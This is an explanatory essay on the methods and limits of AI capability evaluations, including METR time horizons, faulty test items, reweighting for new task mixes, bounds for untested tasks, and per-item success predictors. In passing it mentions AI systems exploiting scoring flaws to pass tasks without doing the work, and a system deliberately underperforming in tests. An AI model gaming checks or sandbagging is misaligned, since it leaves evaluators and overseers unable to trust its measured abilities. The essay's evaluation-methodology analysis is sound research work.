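Zhou and colleagues' rubrics have a similar limit because their top level, "5+", has no upper end. With a slope of 1, a fitted ability of 6 means that a system solves 73% of the level-5 items in the battery, not that it can meet level-6 demands.

For systems that do well at level 5, the 2025 preprint relies on its artificial point, the assumed success rate of zero at level 20 that carries half the total weight. Suppose a system solves 90% of the items at each of levels 2 to 5. The curve that best fits those four rates is a flat line, which never reaches 50%. With the zero at level 20 added, a least-squares fit crosses 50% at about level 9. If the zero is at level 10 instead, the same answers give an ability of about 6.5.

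If each level divides the number of people who can succeed by ten, as the scales assume, Romero and colleagues' formula converts an ability estimate of 6.5 to one person in a million and an estimate of 9 to roughly one in 300 million. The system's answers give no basis for choosing between the two estimates.

The artificial point does little harm to ability estimates for systems whose success rate clearly drops within the tested levels, but it adds little information when the drop has only just begun. For example, curves with slopes of 1 and 0.5 that both pass through 80% at level 5 cross 50% at levels 6.4 and 7.8. Both are practically at zero by level 20, so the point rules out only much shallower curves. The 2026 version in *Nature* fits individual items instead of level averages, but its scale still ends at 5+. Any ability estimate well above 5 comes from the assumed shape of the curve,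 whether or not the fit includes an artificial zero.

Solving this would require harder items, new rubric levels for 6 and above, and raters who can tell those levels apart. Telling them apart may be difficult if the rater is a language model weaker than the systems under test.

### Faulty items at the top

Errors in test items matter most for the strongest systems. Suppose 3% of a test's items have wrong answer keys, so correct answers to them are marked wrong. For a system that fails 30% of the sound items, the faulty ones cause about 9% of its failures. For a system that fails only 2% of the sound items, they cause about 61%, so its score mostly reflects the quality of the test.

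The effect of faulty tasks on a horizon estimate depends on whether the faults caused failures or successes. Suppose the earlier suite, whose longest tasks take 16 hours, has 20 tasks of that length, and a model succeeds on 16 of them. With a slope of 1, the estimated horizon is 64 hours. If two of the four failures were on impossible tasks, the real success rate was 16 out of 18 and the horizon is 128 hours. If all four were on impossible tasks, the model succeeded on every possible task and the horizon has no finite estimate. If instead two of the successes came from exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the real rate was 14 out of 20 and the horizon is 37 hours.

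Impossible short tasks, by contrast, can greatly increase a strong system's estimated horizon. A system with a slope of 1 and a horizon of 64 hours should succeed on 98.5% of one-hour tasks. If one in 20 of those tasks is impossible, it succeeds on about 94%, which is what the shallow curve with a horizon of 256 hours predicts.

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a system could easily pass without doing the work. METR also uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for such shortcuts in each new system's runs. One reason METR gives for not reporting a 99% horizon is that a single broken task could determine the result.

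Broken tasks are harder to spot at the top of the difficulty range, where few systems or people have succeeded. Both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed every attempt at one public task, called "which_does_worse". It is impossible to tell from those failures alone whether the task is hard or impossible. A person's success would show that it can be done, but METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. Timing more people on long tasks would therefore improve the suite by giving more accurate task lengths and showing that the tasks can be done.

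### Lower bounds, intervals and rankings

The safest claims stay close to what a system did. According to Cotra, METR's data included 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. These counts don't depend on a fitted curve. METR also found that the system's horizon stayed above eight hours when METR treated every longer task as an eight-hour one, so that result did not depend on badly overestimated lengths for the longest tasks.

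A lower bound on the horizon itself has to allow for the other analysis choices. The bottom of METR's interval was 5.3 hours, and the private tasks with corrected times gave a little over five. Nearly all of the analyses therefore support a horizon of at least about five hours on tasks like METR's. A figure of twelve hours depends on including the public research tasks and fitting a separate slope for each system.

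Rankings of systems can be more reliable than the ability estimates themselves, because estimates based on the same tasks share many of their errors. A reply written on METR's behalf to the bigger-boat post accepts that Opus 4.6's true horizon was beyond what the suite could measure accurately, but argues that differences between systems are generally significant because most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

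Estimating ability beyond the hardest tested task works best when all systems share the same slope. If one system succeeds on 80% of the 16-hour tasks and another on 60%, their horizons are 64 and 24 hours with a slope of 1, and 256 and 36 hours with a slope of 0.5. The order is the same with either slope, but the ratio between the horizons rises from 2.7 to 7.

When each system has its own slope, the ranking of systems can change too. A system that succeeds on 75% of the 16-hour tasks with a slope of 0.5 has a horizon of 144 hours, which is longer than that of a system that succeeds on 80% with a slope of 1. METR's original estimates contain a similar reversal. Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (289 minutes versus 173) but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes versus 32). Which system ranks higher depends on the success rate a user needs, and the 80% figures are based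 on far more tasks.

Evaluators can also rank systems without placing them on the scale. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. The judgement rested mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. It supports ranking the two systems on that sort of work but gives no estimate of how many hours separate them.

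## Conditions for carrying results over to untested kinds of task

To estimate success on harder items of the same kind, an evaluator extends a curve along a scale that the test already uses. A different kind of task may have no such curve, and the evaluator first has to explain why the old results apply. This problem often arises when a company has tested an AI system on one mix of tasks and its customers use it for another.

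### Averaging over a new mix

Suppose tasks fall into three classes, and a system succeeds on 90% of class A, 60% of class B and 20% of class C. The classes could be demand levels from a rubric, or any other features that someone can identify before running the system. For any mix of these tasks,

expected success = sum over the classes of (share of the mix × success rate).

A test with 50% A, 40% B and 10% C gives

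0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 71%.

If the mix in use is 20% A, 30% B and 50% C, the same system gets

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 46%.

An evaluator can get the same answer by weighting each test item by its class's share in use divided by that class's share in the test. The weights are 0.4 for A, 0.75 for B and 5 for C. In a test of 100 items, the system solves 45 from A, 24 from B and 2 from C, so the weighted total is 45 × 0.4 + 24 × 0.75 + 2 × 5 = 46. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) gives the general proof.

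Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the mix of features changes but the chance of success for given features stays the same. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) traces the term to a paper from 2000, though demographers had been doing the associated calculation for about a century.

Large weights make the result noisy. Each of the ten class C items now counts five times, which raises the standard error from about 4 percentage points to about 7. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a common remedy, which is to correct partially by raising the weights to a power. With a power of one half, the estimate is 61% and its standard error is about 5 points. Partial correction is a poor choice here because it reduces the standard error by 2 points but adds 15 points of bias.

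The evaluator also needs to know the new mix. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes estimating it from usage logs or other records of what people ask. This works best for a product with a narrow purpose. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that in open-ended conversation, what users type next depends on the system's responses and the interface, so past logs may not describe future use. For example, customers who find that a system handles class A well may start bringing it more tasks from class C.

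### Five conditions and how they fail

The calculation is valid if five conditions hold:

1. Tasks with the same features have the same chance of success in the test and in use.
2. The features include everything that affects success and differs between the two settings.
3. The tested items cover the combinations of features that occur in use.
4. The system, its tools and its prompting are unchanged.
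5. People or programs judge success in the same way.

One condition is that the features of a task relate to success in the same way in the new setting. This relation can change when a new version of a software library makes a memorised answer wrong, even though the question's rated demands stay the same. Small differences in how people collect test items can matter too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Image classifiers did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in the images. Comparisons between systems may therefore hold in a new setting even when the original scores overestimate performance there.

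Performance can fall even if this relation stays the same. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) trained 81 language models and tested them on prompts from other periods, user groups and regions. Even moderate shifts were associated with an average performance loss of 73%. Some of that loss could come from a change in the mix of classes alone. In the example above, such a change lowered overall success from 71% to 46% while the success rate within each class stayed the same.

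**The classification must not leave out features that affect success.** Suppose an evaluator classifies documents only by length. Half of the long documents in the test are plain reports, which the system summarises correctly 90% of the time, and half are contracts full of cross-references, which it summarises correctly 30% of the time. Its success rate on long documents is therefore 60%. If 90% of the long documents in use are contracts, that rate falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. Reweighting by length cannot correct this drop. The problem resembles differential item functioning, except that the gap is between two settings instead of two groups of test-takers.

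More items of the same kind will not reveal the missing feature. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, good results on a legal benchmark fit both "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about a supplied text". The two descriptions predict the same results on every item in the benchmark, but different results on a request to find current case law. An evaluator has to vary the suspected feature to tell them apart.

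**Coverage of combinations.** Suppose a system is tested on short easy tasks (95% success), long easy tasks (80%) and short hard tasks (60%), but not on long hard ones. If length and hardness each multiply the success rate by a fixed factor, the system should solve 51% of the long hard tasks. If they each multiply the odds of success by a fixed factor, it should solve 24%. Both rules fit the three tested groups perfectly, so these results can't show which prediction is right. *STaD* (2026) offers a way to investigate failures on combined tasks. It takes questions a model got wrong and reveals the intermediate steps one after another. This shows which steps the model can do alone and where it needs help.

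**An unchanged system.** In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added an average of 12 percentage points on FrontierMath. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million also added 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but a similar increase made almost no difference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. A small-budget test can therefore understate a model's ability much more on some kinds of task than on others.

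The models in that study could also submit many answers, and the best one counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 8 when they did not. A user who doesn't already know the answer cannot give this feedback, so the larger gain won't carry over to most real use. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a statement about a model's capabilities omits how the testers ran the model, it is really about a testing configuration.

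Most products also add components that the original test did not include. A law firm may use a model with a search tool and have lawyers check its memos. Suppose the tool makes an error in 10% of memos, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 80% of errors. Multiplying the rates gives an error in 2% of the checked memos. But if that study used cruder errors, and lawyers catch only 40% of this tool's errors, the figure is 6%. Reynolds's main point is that combining two sound studies does not guarantee a sound conclusion, because the second may concern different errors, people or conditions. He cites legal-research companies that advertised that the way their tools were built kept them free of hallucinations. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

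Success must be judged by the same standard on the tested and untested tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automatic marking with the judgement of the software's maintainers. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. At that rate, a score of 60% means that about 30% of attempts both pass and are good enough to use.

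Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests written to check one specific change can be too strict. If maintainers would accept a tenth of the contributions that failed the tests, the usable share would rise from 30% to 34%. METR does not treat the rejected half as a limit on ability, because the AI systems, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

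### A causal diagram of the assumptions

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a way of writing down which differences between two settings are harmless. They call a result transportable if it can be calculated for the new setting from experiments in the old one and observations in the new one, whatever the unknown details of the causes. Their "selection diagrams" show where the settings may differ. For the calculation above, the diagram is

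```
setting  →  task features  →  success  ←  system, tools and marking
```

An arrow means a direct influence, and "setting" is either the test or real use. The only arrow from "setting" leads to the task features, so moving from the test to real use changes only the mix of tasks. Leaving out an arrow from "setting" to "success" assumes that tasks with the same features have the same success rate in both settings. Leaving out an arrow from "setting" to the last item assumes that the system, tools and marking stay the same. Adding either arrow makes the reweighting formula invalid unless the evaluator has further information.

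Data on the tasks' features may not be enough to determine which diagram is right. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a medical trial in Los Angeles records language proficiency but not age, and researchers want to apply its results in New York, where proficiency is different. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, and proficiency is only a sign of age. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers need to adjust the results. If they are the same age but learn the language earlier, the original average is already correct and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded proficiency levels could be the same in both cases.

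Document length raises the same problem. Documents may be longer in use because more of them are contracts, or because harmless boilerplate has been added to the same documents. Carrying results over requires knowing why they are longer.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing possible problems sounds prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. To draw the diagram, the evaluator has to state the assumptions.

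There is evidence that reweighting on recorded features is often not enough. Jin and colleagues analysed 680 studies in which research teams at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. They used results from one site to predict those at another, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and education. The prediction intervals missed the actual results too often, even though the teams had tried to follow the same procedure.

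Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standardised scale, the hidden difference between two sites was often smaller than the visible one. A researcher could then use the visible difference to decide how much to widen an interval. Jin and colleagues limit this finding to well-controlled studies that differ in many small, accidental ways. Applying it to AI benchmarks is risky because developers may train systems on tasks that resemble the test, which pushes success on the test in one direction.

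### Bounds for an untested class

Now suppose that 30% of the tasks in use belong to a class D that nobody has tested. The rest are 20% A, 30% B and 20% C. The tested classes contribute

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 40%

to overall success. Class D can add anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, so overall success lies between 40% and 70%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains this approach, which economists call partial identification. It reports every value that fits the data and the stated assumptions, instead of picking one.

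Testing items from class D would narrow this range, but testing more items from A, B and C would not, no matter how many. If the system solved 2 of 20 items from D, the estimate for overall success would be 43%, with a margin of about 4 points because the sample from D is small.

Without such a test, the range can shrink only through an assumption.

| Assumption about class D | Overall success in use |
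|---|---|
| None | 40% to 70% |
| At least as hard as C | 40% to 46% |
| Same average success as the tested tasks in use | 57% |

If D is at least as hard as C, the system solves at most 20% of it, which adds at most 6 points. The upper limit of 46% matches the earlier estimate because, at best, the system does as well on D as on C. The lower limit stays at 40%, since the system might fail every task in D.

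An evaluator who leaves D out and rescales the rest gets 57% (0.40 / 0.70). This figure relies on the strongest assumption in the table, although it looks neutral, and it lies outside the range that applies if D is at least as hard as C. Manski calls the equivalent assumption for missing data rarely credible, except in an ideal randomised experiment. The assumption is especially doubtful if the test's makers left D out because its tasks were long or difficult to mark. Under Manski's more general "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust.

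### Why the ordering works for abilities but not for propensities

The narrower range depends on monotonicity, the assumption that success never rises as tasks become more demanding. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how such assumptions can give useful limits for unobserved conditions.

Monotonicity is plausible for abilities. A system that can carry out a five-step proof can usually carry out its first three steps, and greater knowledge of chemistry should not make a chemistry question harder. But D must demand at least as much as C on every relevant scale. If D needs more logic and less knowledge, a system that is strong in logic and weak in knowledge may do better on D than on C. Monotonicity also may not hold for computing time. McFadyen and colleagues found that models working on HealthBench often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse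 one.

Propensities, which are tendencies such as caution or a preference for one kind of option, do not work this way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* models them with an "ideal band", in which a system succeeds if it has neither too little nor too much of the tendency:

P = A × σ(slope × (propensity − lower limit)) × σ(slope × (upper limit − propensity)).

Here σ is the logistic curve, and A scales the result so that P reaches 100% in the middle of the band. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor approaches 1, leaving the ordinary ability curve.

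One item offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. The paper gives this item a band from −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion. With a basic slope of 1, which the paper makes steeper for narrow bands, the chance of success is 100% at −1, about 54% at either limit and about 4% two levels beyond either limit. Systems fail the item by choosing the 1% chance of $500 if they are too risk-seeking, or the certain $10 if they are too risk-averse.

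When success depends on a system's preferences, tasks have no single order from easy to hard. Suppose a system has to choose the pot with more money, and a red pot holds $100. A system with a slight preference for red fails if the blue pot holds $101 but not if it holds $200. A system that prefers blue gets both right, but it would fail the close comparison if the colours were swapped. Which version of the close comparison is harder depends on the system. If success in class D depends on such a preference, poor results on C do not justify the upper limit of 46%, and the range goes back to 40% to 70%. Adding propensities to the rated demands also improved predictions for withheld benchmarks.

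### Showing that a system can or cannot do something

Suppose the set-up is fixed and raising a task's demands never makes success more likely. Then a system that reliably solves one task should also solve any task that demands no more on any scale, and a system that reliably fails a task should also fail any task that demands at least as much on every scale.

This symmetry disappears when the set-up can change. One successful set-up is enough to show that a system can do something, but to show that it cannot, an evaluator has to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can give lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. For example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark.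 With new scaffolding, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

The best objection to the "can" half is that one success may be weak evidence about other tasks or other attempts. A system with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The task may also resemble the system's training data. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single success of this kind shows that a task is feasible, not how often the agent will succeed. Such a success is still useful as a warning, but a business deciding whether to rely on the agent needs the success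 rate over many attempts and many kinds of app.

The best objection to the "cannot" half is that a safety decision rarely requires proof about every possible set-up. Barnett and Thiergart concede that for misuse by people, all that matters is what those people could get the system to do. Evaluators may have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. If evaluators make 60 independent attempts and all fail, the success rate for that set-up is probably below 5%. If results also stop improving over a wide range of budgets, as they did on HealthBench, this is further evidence against success with a somewhat larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues caution that such a plateau may reflect their protocol, and that other tools might still raise the score.

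I would put more weight on a "cannot" that names the attacker, the budget and the methods tried than on a general one.

 

A claim of that kind holds only while its conditions hold. If somebody publishes or steals the model's weights, attackers can use the same methods as the evaluators and keep trying for longer. Such a claim also gives little reassurance about a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that the evaluators never found or deliberately underperform in tests.

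## Tests of prediction on withheld and new tasks

An evaluator can test some of these conditions by hiding part of the data, fitting a predictor to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. The test becomes harder as the hidden tasks differ more from the others. Predicting results on random questions from a familiar benchmark is fairly easy. Predicting results on a new benchmark is harder, and predicting results on the real work that people give to AI systems is harder still.

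### AUROC and calibration error

A predictor assigns each item a probability of success. These probabilities can rank the items in the wrong order, or be too high or too low, and researchers measure the two faults separately.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures how well a predictor orders items. Among all pairs of one item that the system solved and one that it failed, AUROC is the share in which the solved item had the higher predicted probability of success, with ties counting as half. For example, a predictor might give 90%, 70% and 40% to three items that the system solved, and 60% and 20% to two that it failed. Only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order (40% against 60%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

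Calibration error measures whether the stated probabilities are right on average. Researchers group items with similar predictions, find the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If the system solves 80 of 100 items predicted at 90%, and 132 of 300 items (44%) predicted at 40%, the calibration error is

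0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.055.

A predictor can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated predictor makes its predictions too low but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Predicting 70% for every item in a benchmark where the system scores 70% gives perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. Those predictions are good enough for someone who will run thousands of similar tasks and cares only about the total score, but they don't help anyone decide which answers to check by hand.

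AUROC also depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. Suppose a system solves 90% of one benchmark and 30% of another of the same size. A predictor that gives every item its benchmark's average success rate has an AUROC of 0.81 over the two benchmarks together, although it cannot distinguish between items within either benchmark.

### Predictions from demand ratings

Zhou and colleagues trained three predictors for each of their 15 language models, using the 16,108 items of the ADeLe battery. The predictors differ in what they know about a question:

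- The demand-based predictor gets the 18 rated demands and the unguessability score. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.
- The word-vector predictor is also a random forest, but it gets the average of the GloVe vectors of the question's words. These are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning.
- The fine-tuned predictor is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to read the question and predict whether the tested model will solve it.

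Training the demand-based predictor took 4 seconds per tested model, and training the word-vector predictor took 160 seconds, both on an ordinary processor. The fine-tuned predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The 4 seconds don't include rating the items, which has to be done only once for all models.

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictors on random items, and on whole tasks and whole benchmarks that were missing from the training data. The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

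| Hidden data | Demand-based | Word-vector | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | Much worse | Much worse |

The fine-tuned predictor ranks random items as well as the demand-based one but does worse on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues suspect that text-based predictors rely more on cues that correlate with success only in the training data. For example, a predictor can identify a benchmark from its wording and use that benchmark's average score, but only if the benchmark was in the training data.

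The drop in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.75 matters in practice, though the weaker predictor is still useful. Suppose a system solves 70% of a set of tasks, and a user gives it only the half with the highest predicted success. If the predicted scores of solved and failed tasks follow two bell curves of equal width, the system will solve about 91% of that half with an AUROC of 0.84 and about 85% with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 70% if the user picked tasks at random.

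The drop was largest for reasoning models, whose AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 lower on withheld benchmarks than on random items, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 lower for the other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drops to the battery. Many of its 20 benchmarks have demands that hardly overlap, so leaving one out removes a whole region of demands from the training data. The battery also has few items hard enough for the best models to fail, which leaves little data for predicting their failures. They expect that a battery with better coverage would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for random items.

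This explanation is plausible but untested. The new benchmarks might instead be hard in ways that the 18 scales don't measure, such as an unusual answer format. Zhou and colleagues cite the low calibration error as support for their explanation, but errors on individual benchmarks can cancel out when the benchmarks are pooled. If the predicted success rate is 70% on two new benchmarks, and the system solves 60% of one and 80% of the other, the predictions are perfectly calibrated for the pair but ten points off for each. Filling the gaps in the battery and repeating the test would help show which explanation is right.

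The results support the demand ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles, which the random forest does not use. The test also does not cover items above the top of the scale. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot continue a downward trend beyond the hardest level in that data.

Each predictor uses only one model's results, so adding other models to the study would not change its predictions. However, somebody must first run every new model on the battery. In their 2026 supplement, Zhou and colleagues contrast this approach with the "observational scaling laws" that Ruan and colleagues fitted to many models at once. These laws can forecast a new model's average score on a benchmark from the computing power used to train it, as long as the benchmark and the model's family were already in the analysis, but they don't predict results on individual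 items.

All 15 models are now old; the newest, OpenAI's o1 and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, date from late 2024 and early 2025. The battery was already becoming too easy for o1, which solved 84% of it and failed about 2,500 items. A model that solved 97% would fail fewer than 500, and many of those failures would probably be due to faulty answer keys. Repeating the test on current systems would therefore require harder items.

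### Predictions from the text of a question

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, also predict success on questions that no model has answered, using the text and no rubrics. They work with "scenarios", which are types of task such as mathematics or factual recall. Within a scenario, the model is

P = σ(baseline + capability 1 × feature 1 + capability 2 × feature 2 + …),

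where σ is the logistic curve. The baseline and the capabilities belong to the language model, and the features belong to the question.

Suppose two language models both have a baseline of 0.5. Model A has capabilities of 1 and 0.4, and model B has −0.5 and 1.

| | Features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.8, −1.5 | 67% | 20% |
| Question 2 | −1.2, 0.5 | 38% | 83% |

Question 1 is the easier one for A but the harder one for B. The Rasch model cannot represent this because it gives each question the same difficulty for everybody.

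Shang and colleagues first estimate the baselines, capabilities and features from a table of which language models solved which questions. They then train a neural network to predict a question's features from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's text. For a new question, the network predicts the features, and the formula turns them into the probability that each language model will solve it.

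The method derives its features from all the language models' answers together, so adding or removing models can change the features, the network trained on them, and every prediction. The features also have no fixed meaning, because an analyst can rotate the axes, adjusting capabilities and features together, without changing any probability. A feature therefore need not correspond to something like logic or knowledge.

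Shang and colleagues took their data from the collection that Stanford CRFM had used for its simpler model. They dropped scenarios with incomplete questions, which left 11 scenarios of 436 to 29,407 questions each. They trained on 80% of the questions in a scenario, then predicted results for the remaining 20% and for questions from the other scenarios.

They calculated the area under the ROC curve in two ways. The first measures how well the predictions rank language models on a single question. The second measures how well the predictions rank questions for a single language model, which Zhou and colleagues' figures also measure.

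Both kinds of ranking worked well within a scenario. Across scenarios, ranking the language models still worked in several cases, especially after training on bAbI QA or WikiFact, but less well in others. Ranking the questions for a given language model transferred much worse, with values much closer to 0.5.

This difference arises because average scores alone rank models fairly well, while ranking questions requires knowing what makes them hard. A model that is strong on one kind of question tends to be strong on others, but a long passage may indicate difficulty in one scenario and be irrelevant in another. The ranking of models, which transfers, may be enough for somebody choosing between two systems, but not for somebody deciding which tasks to give to one system.

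Shang and colleagues summarise each set of results by its 90th percentile, the value that only the best tenth exceed. This makes the good results look better than an average would, so they can't be compared with Zhou and colleagues' averages. But it makes the bad result more convincing, because if the 90th percentile is not far above 0.5, the ranking of questions was no better than that for nine out of ten language models.

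The formula also reuses each language model's baseline from the training scenario. If a model solves 90% of the questions in an easy training scenario and 30% in a hard new one, predictions for the hard scenario may be far too optimistic. The area under the curve would not show this because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the predicted probabilities, and Shang and colleagues don't report calibration.

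The difference in transfer between ratings and text across the two studies could come from how the predictors were trained, since Shang and colleagues trained on one scenario at a time and Zhou and colleagues trained on many benchmarks. The comparison within Zhou and colleagues' study is fairer because all three predictors had the same training items, and the ratings still transferred better. Shang and colleagues' model ranked language models better than a Rasch-type model or average scores did, but its advantage over a plain regression on the embeddings varied by scenario. Shang and colleagues recommend using such methods to supplement testing on representative tasks, not to replace it.

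### Other domains, messier tasks and judgement

METR examined a larger change in tasks by measuring time horizons in domains outside its usual suite of software tasks. It found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons. It expects horizons on all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

So the rate of progress seems to carry over to other kinds of work better than the level does. Kwa's horizon for using a computer by sight is 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software, so applying a software horizon to other work can be wrong by that much.

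Even within software, a model's horizon gives little information about whether it will solve a particular task. GPT-5 always solved some tasks close to its horizon and always failed others. Predicting a 50% chance of success for every one of these tasks would be well calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

In its original study, METR also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. Most jobs are messier than the tasks in the suite, since they tend to involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR later found that measured performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

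Stricter grading can shorten a system's horizon far more than it lowers its success rate. If reviewers reject a quarter of the work that passes the automatic tests, regardless of task length, a system must pass those tests 67% of the time to have a 50% chance of acceptance. For a system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, this shortens the horizon to about 38 minutes. If reviewers reject half, the system has no 50% horizon, because even a perfect record on the automatic tests would only just reach 50% acceptance.

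In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that need judgement and give little or no quick feedback. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

One likely reason is that developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This method works well in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

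These results suggest that we shouldn't assume a long horizon in software carries over to research judgement, but they don't show how large the gap is. Because no system succeeded at the evaluation task, it cannot distinguish a system that nearly produced something useful from one that was nowhere close. It would also help to know how often METR's staff find people's designs useful. If they reject most of those too, the AI systems' failure is weaker evidence of a gap.

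Unlike Zhou and colleagues and Shang and colleagues, who made a prediction for each hidden item and scored it, METR compared results across kinds of work. Such comparisons can show that a horizon fails to transfer from one kind of work to another without showing that any other method would have predicted the right value.

### Work that researchers delegate

Like other benchmarks, withheld benchmarks have short instructions and a marking rule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is closer to real use because it covers tasks that the company's researchers gave coding agents during their own work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

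| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the middle of the two October bands has a slope of 0.66 and crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, far below the about 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project and works three times as fast, 2.2 hours would correspond to 6.6 hours on METR's scale. OpenAI also doesn't count a task as a success if a researcher stepped in once, even if the agent did nearly all the work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% success rate on one kind of coding as agents failing 75% of the tasks, but the agents may have needed only a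 little help on some of those.

The kind of work mattered more to success than the length of the task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. On the October curve, a gap that large corresponds to a 40-fold difference in task length. Length may explain some of the gap, if monitoring tasks are usually shorter, but an evaluator who knew only how long each task takes people would have failed to predict most of it.

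Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

The direction of this finding is convincing, but its size depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Naam used benchmark horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly, so errors in the estimates add to any real gap. Real work also includes tasks that no agent could finish alone, perhaps because only a colleague has the necessary information. With a slope of 0.66, making 15% of tasks impossible would cut the 50% horizon by about 40% and the 80% horizon by about 88%.

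The trend also depends on the choice of success rate. Curves through the two bands for each month put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. These horizons are rough estimates because all except the October 50% horizon lie outside the two bands.

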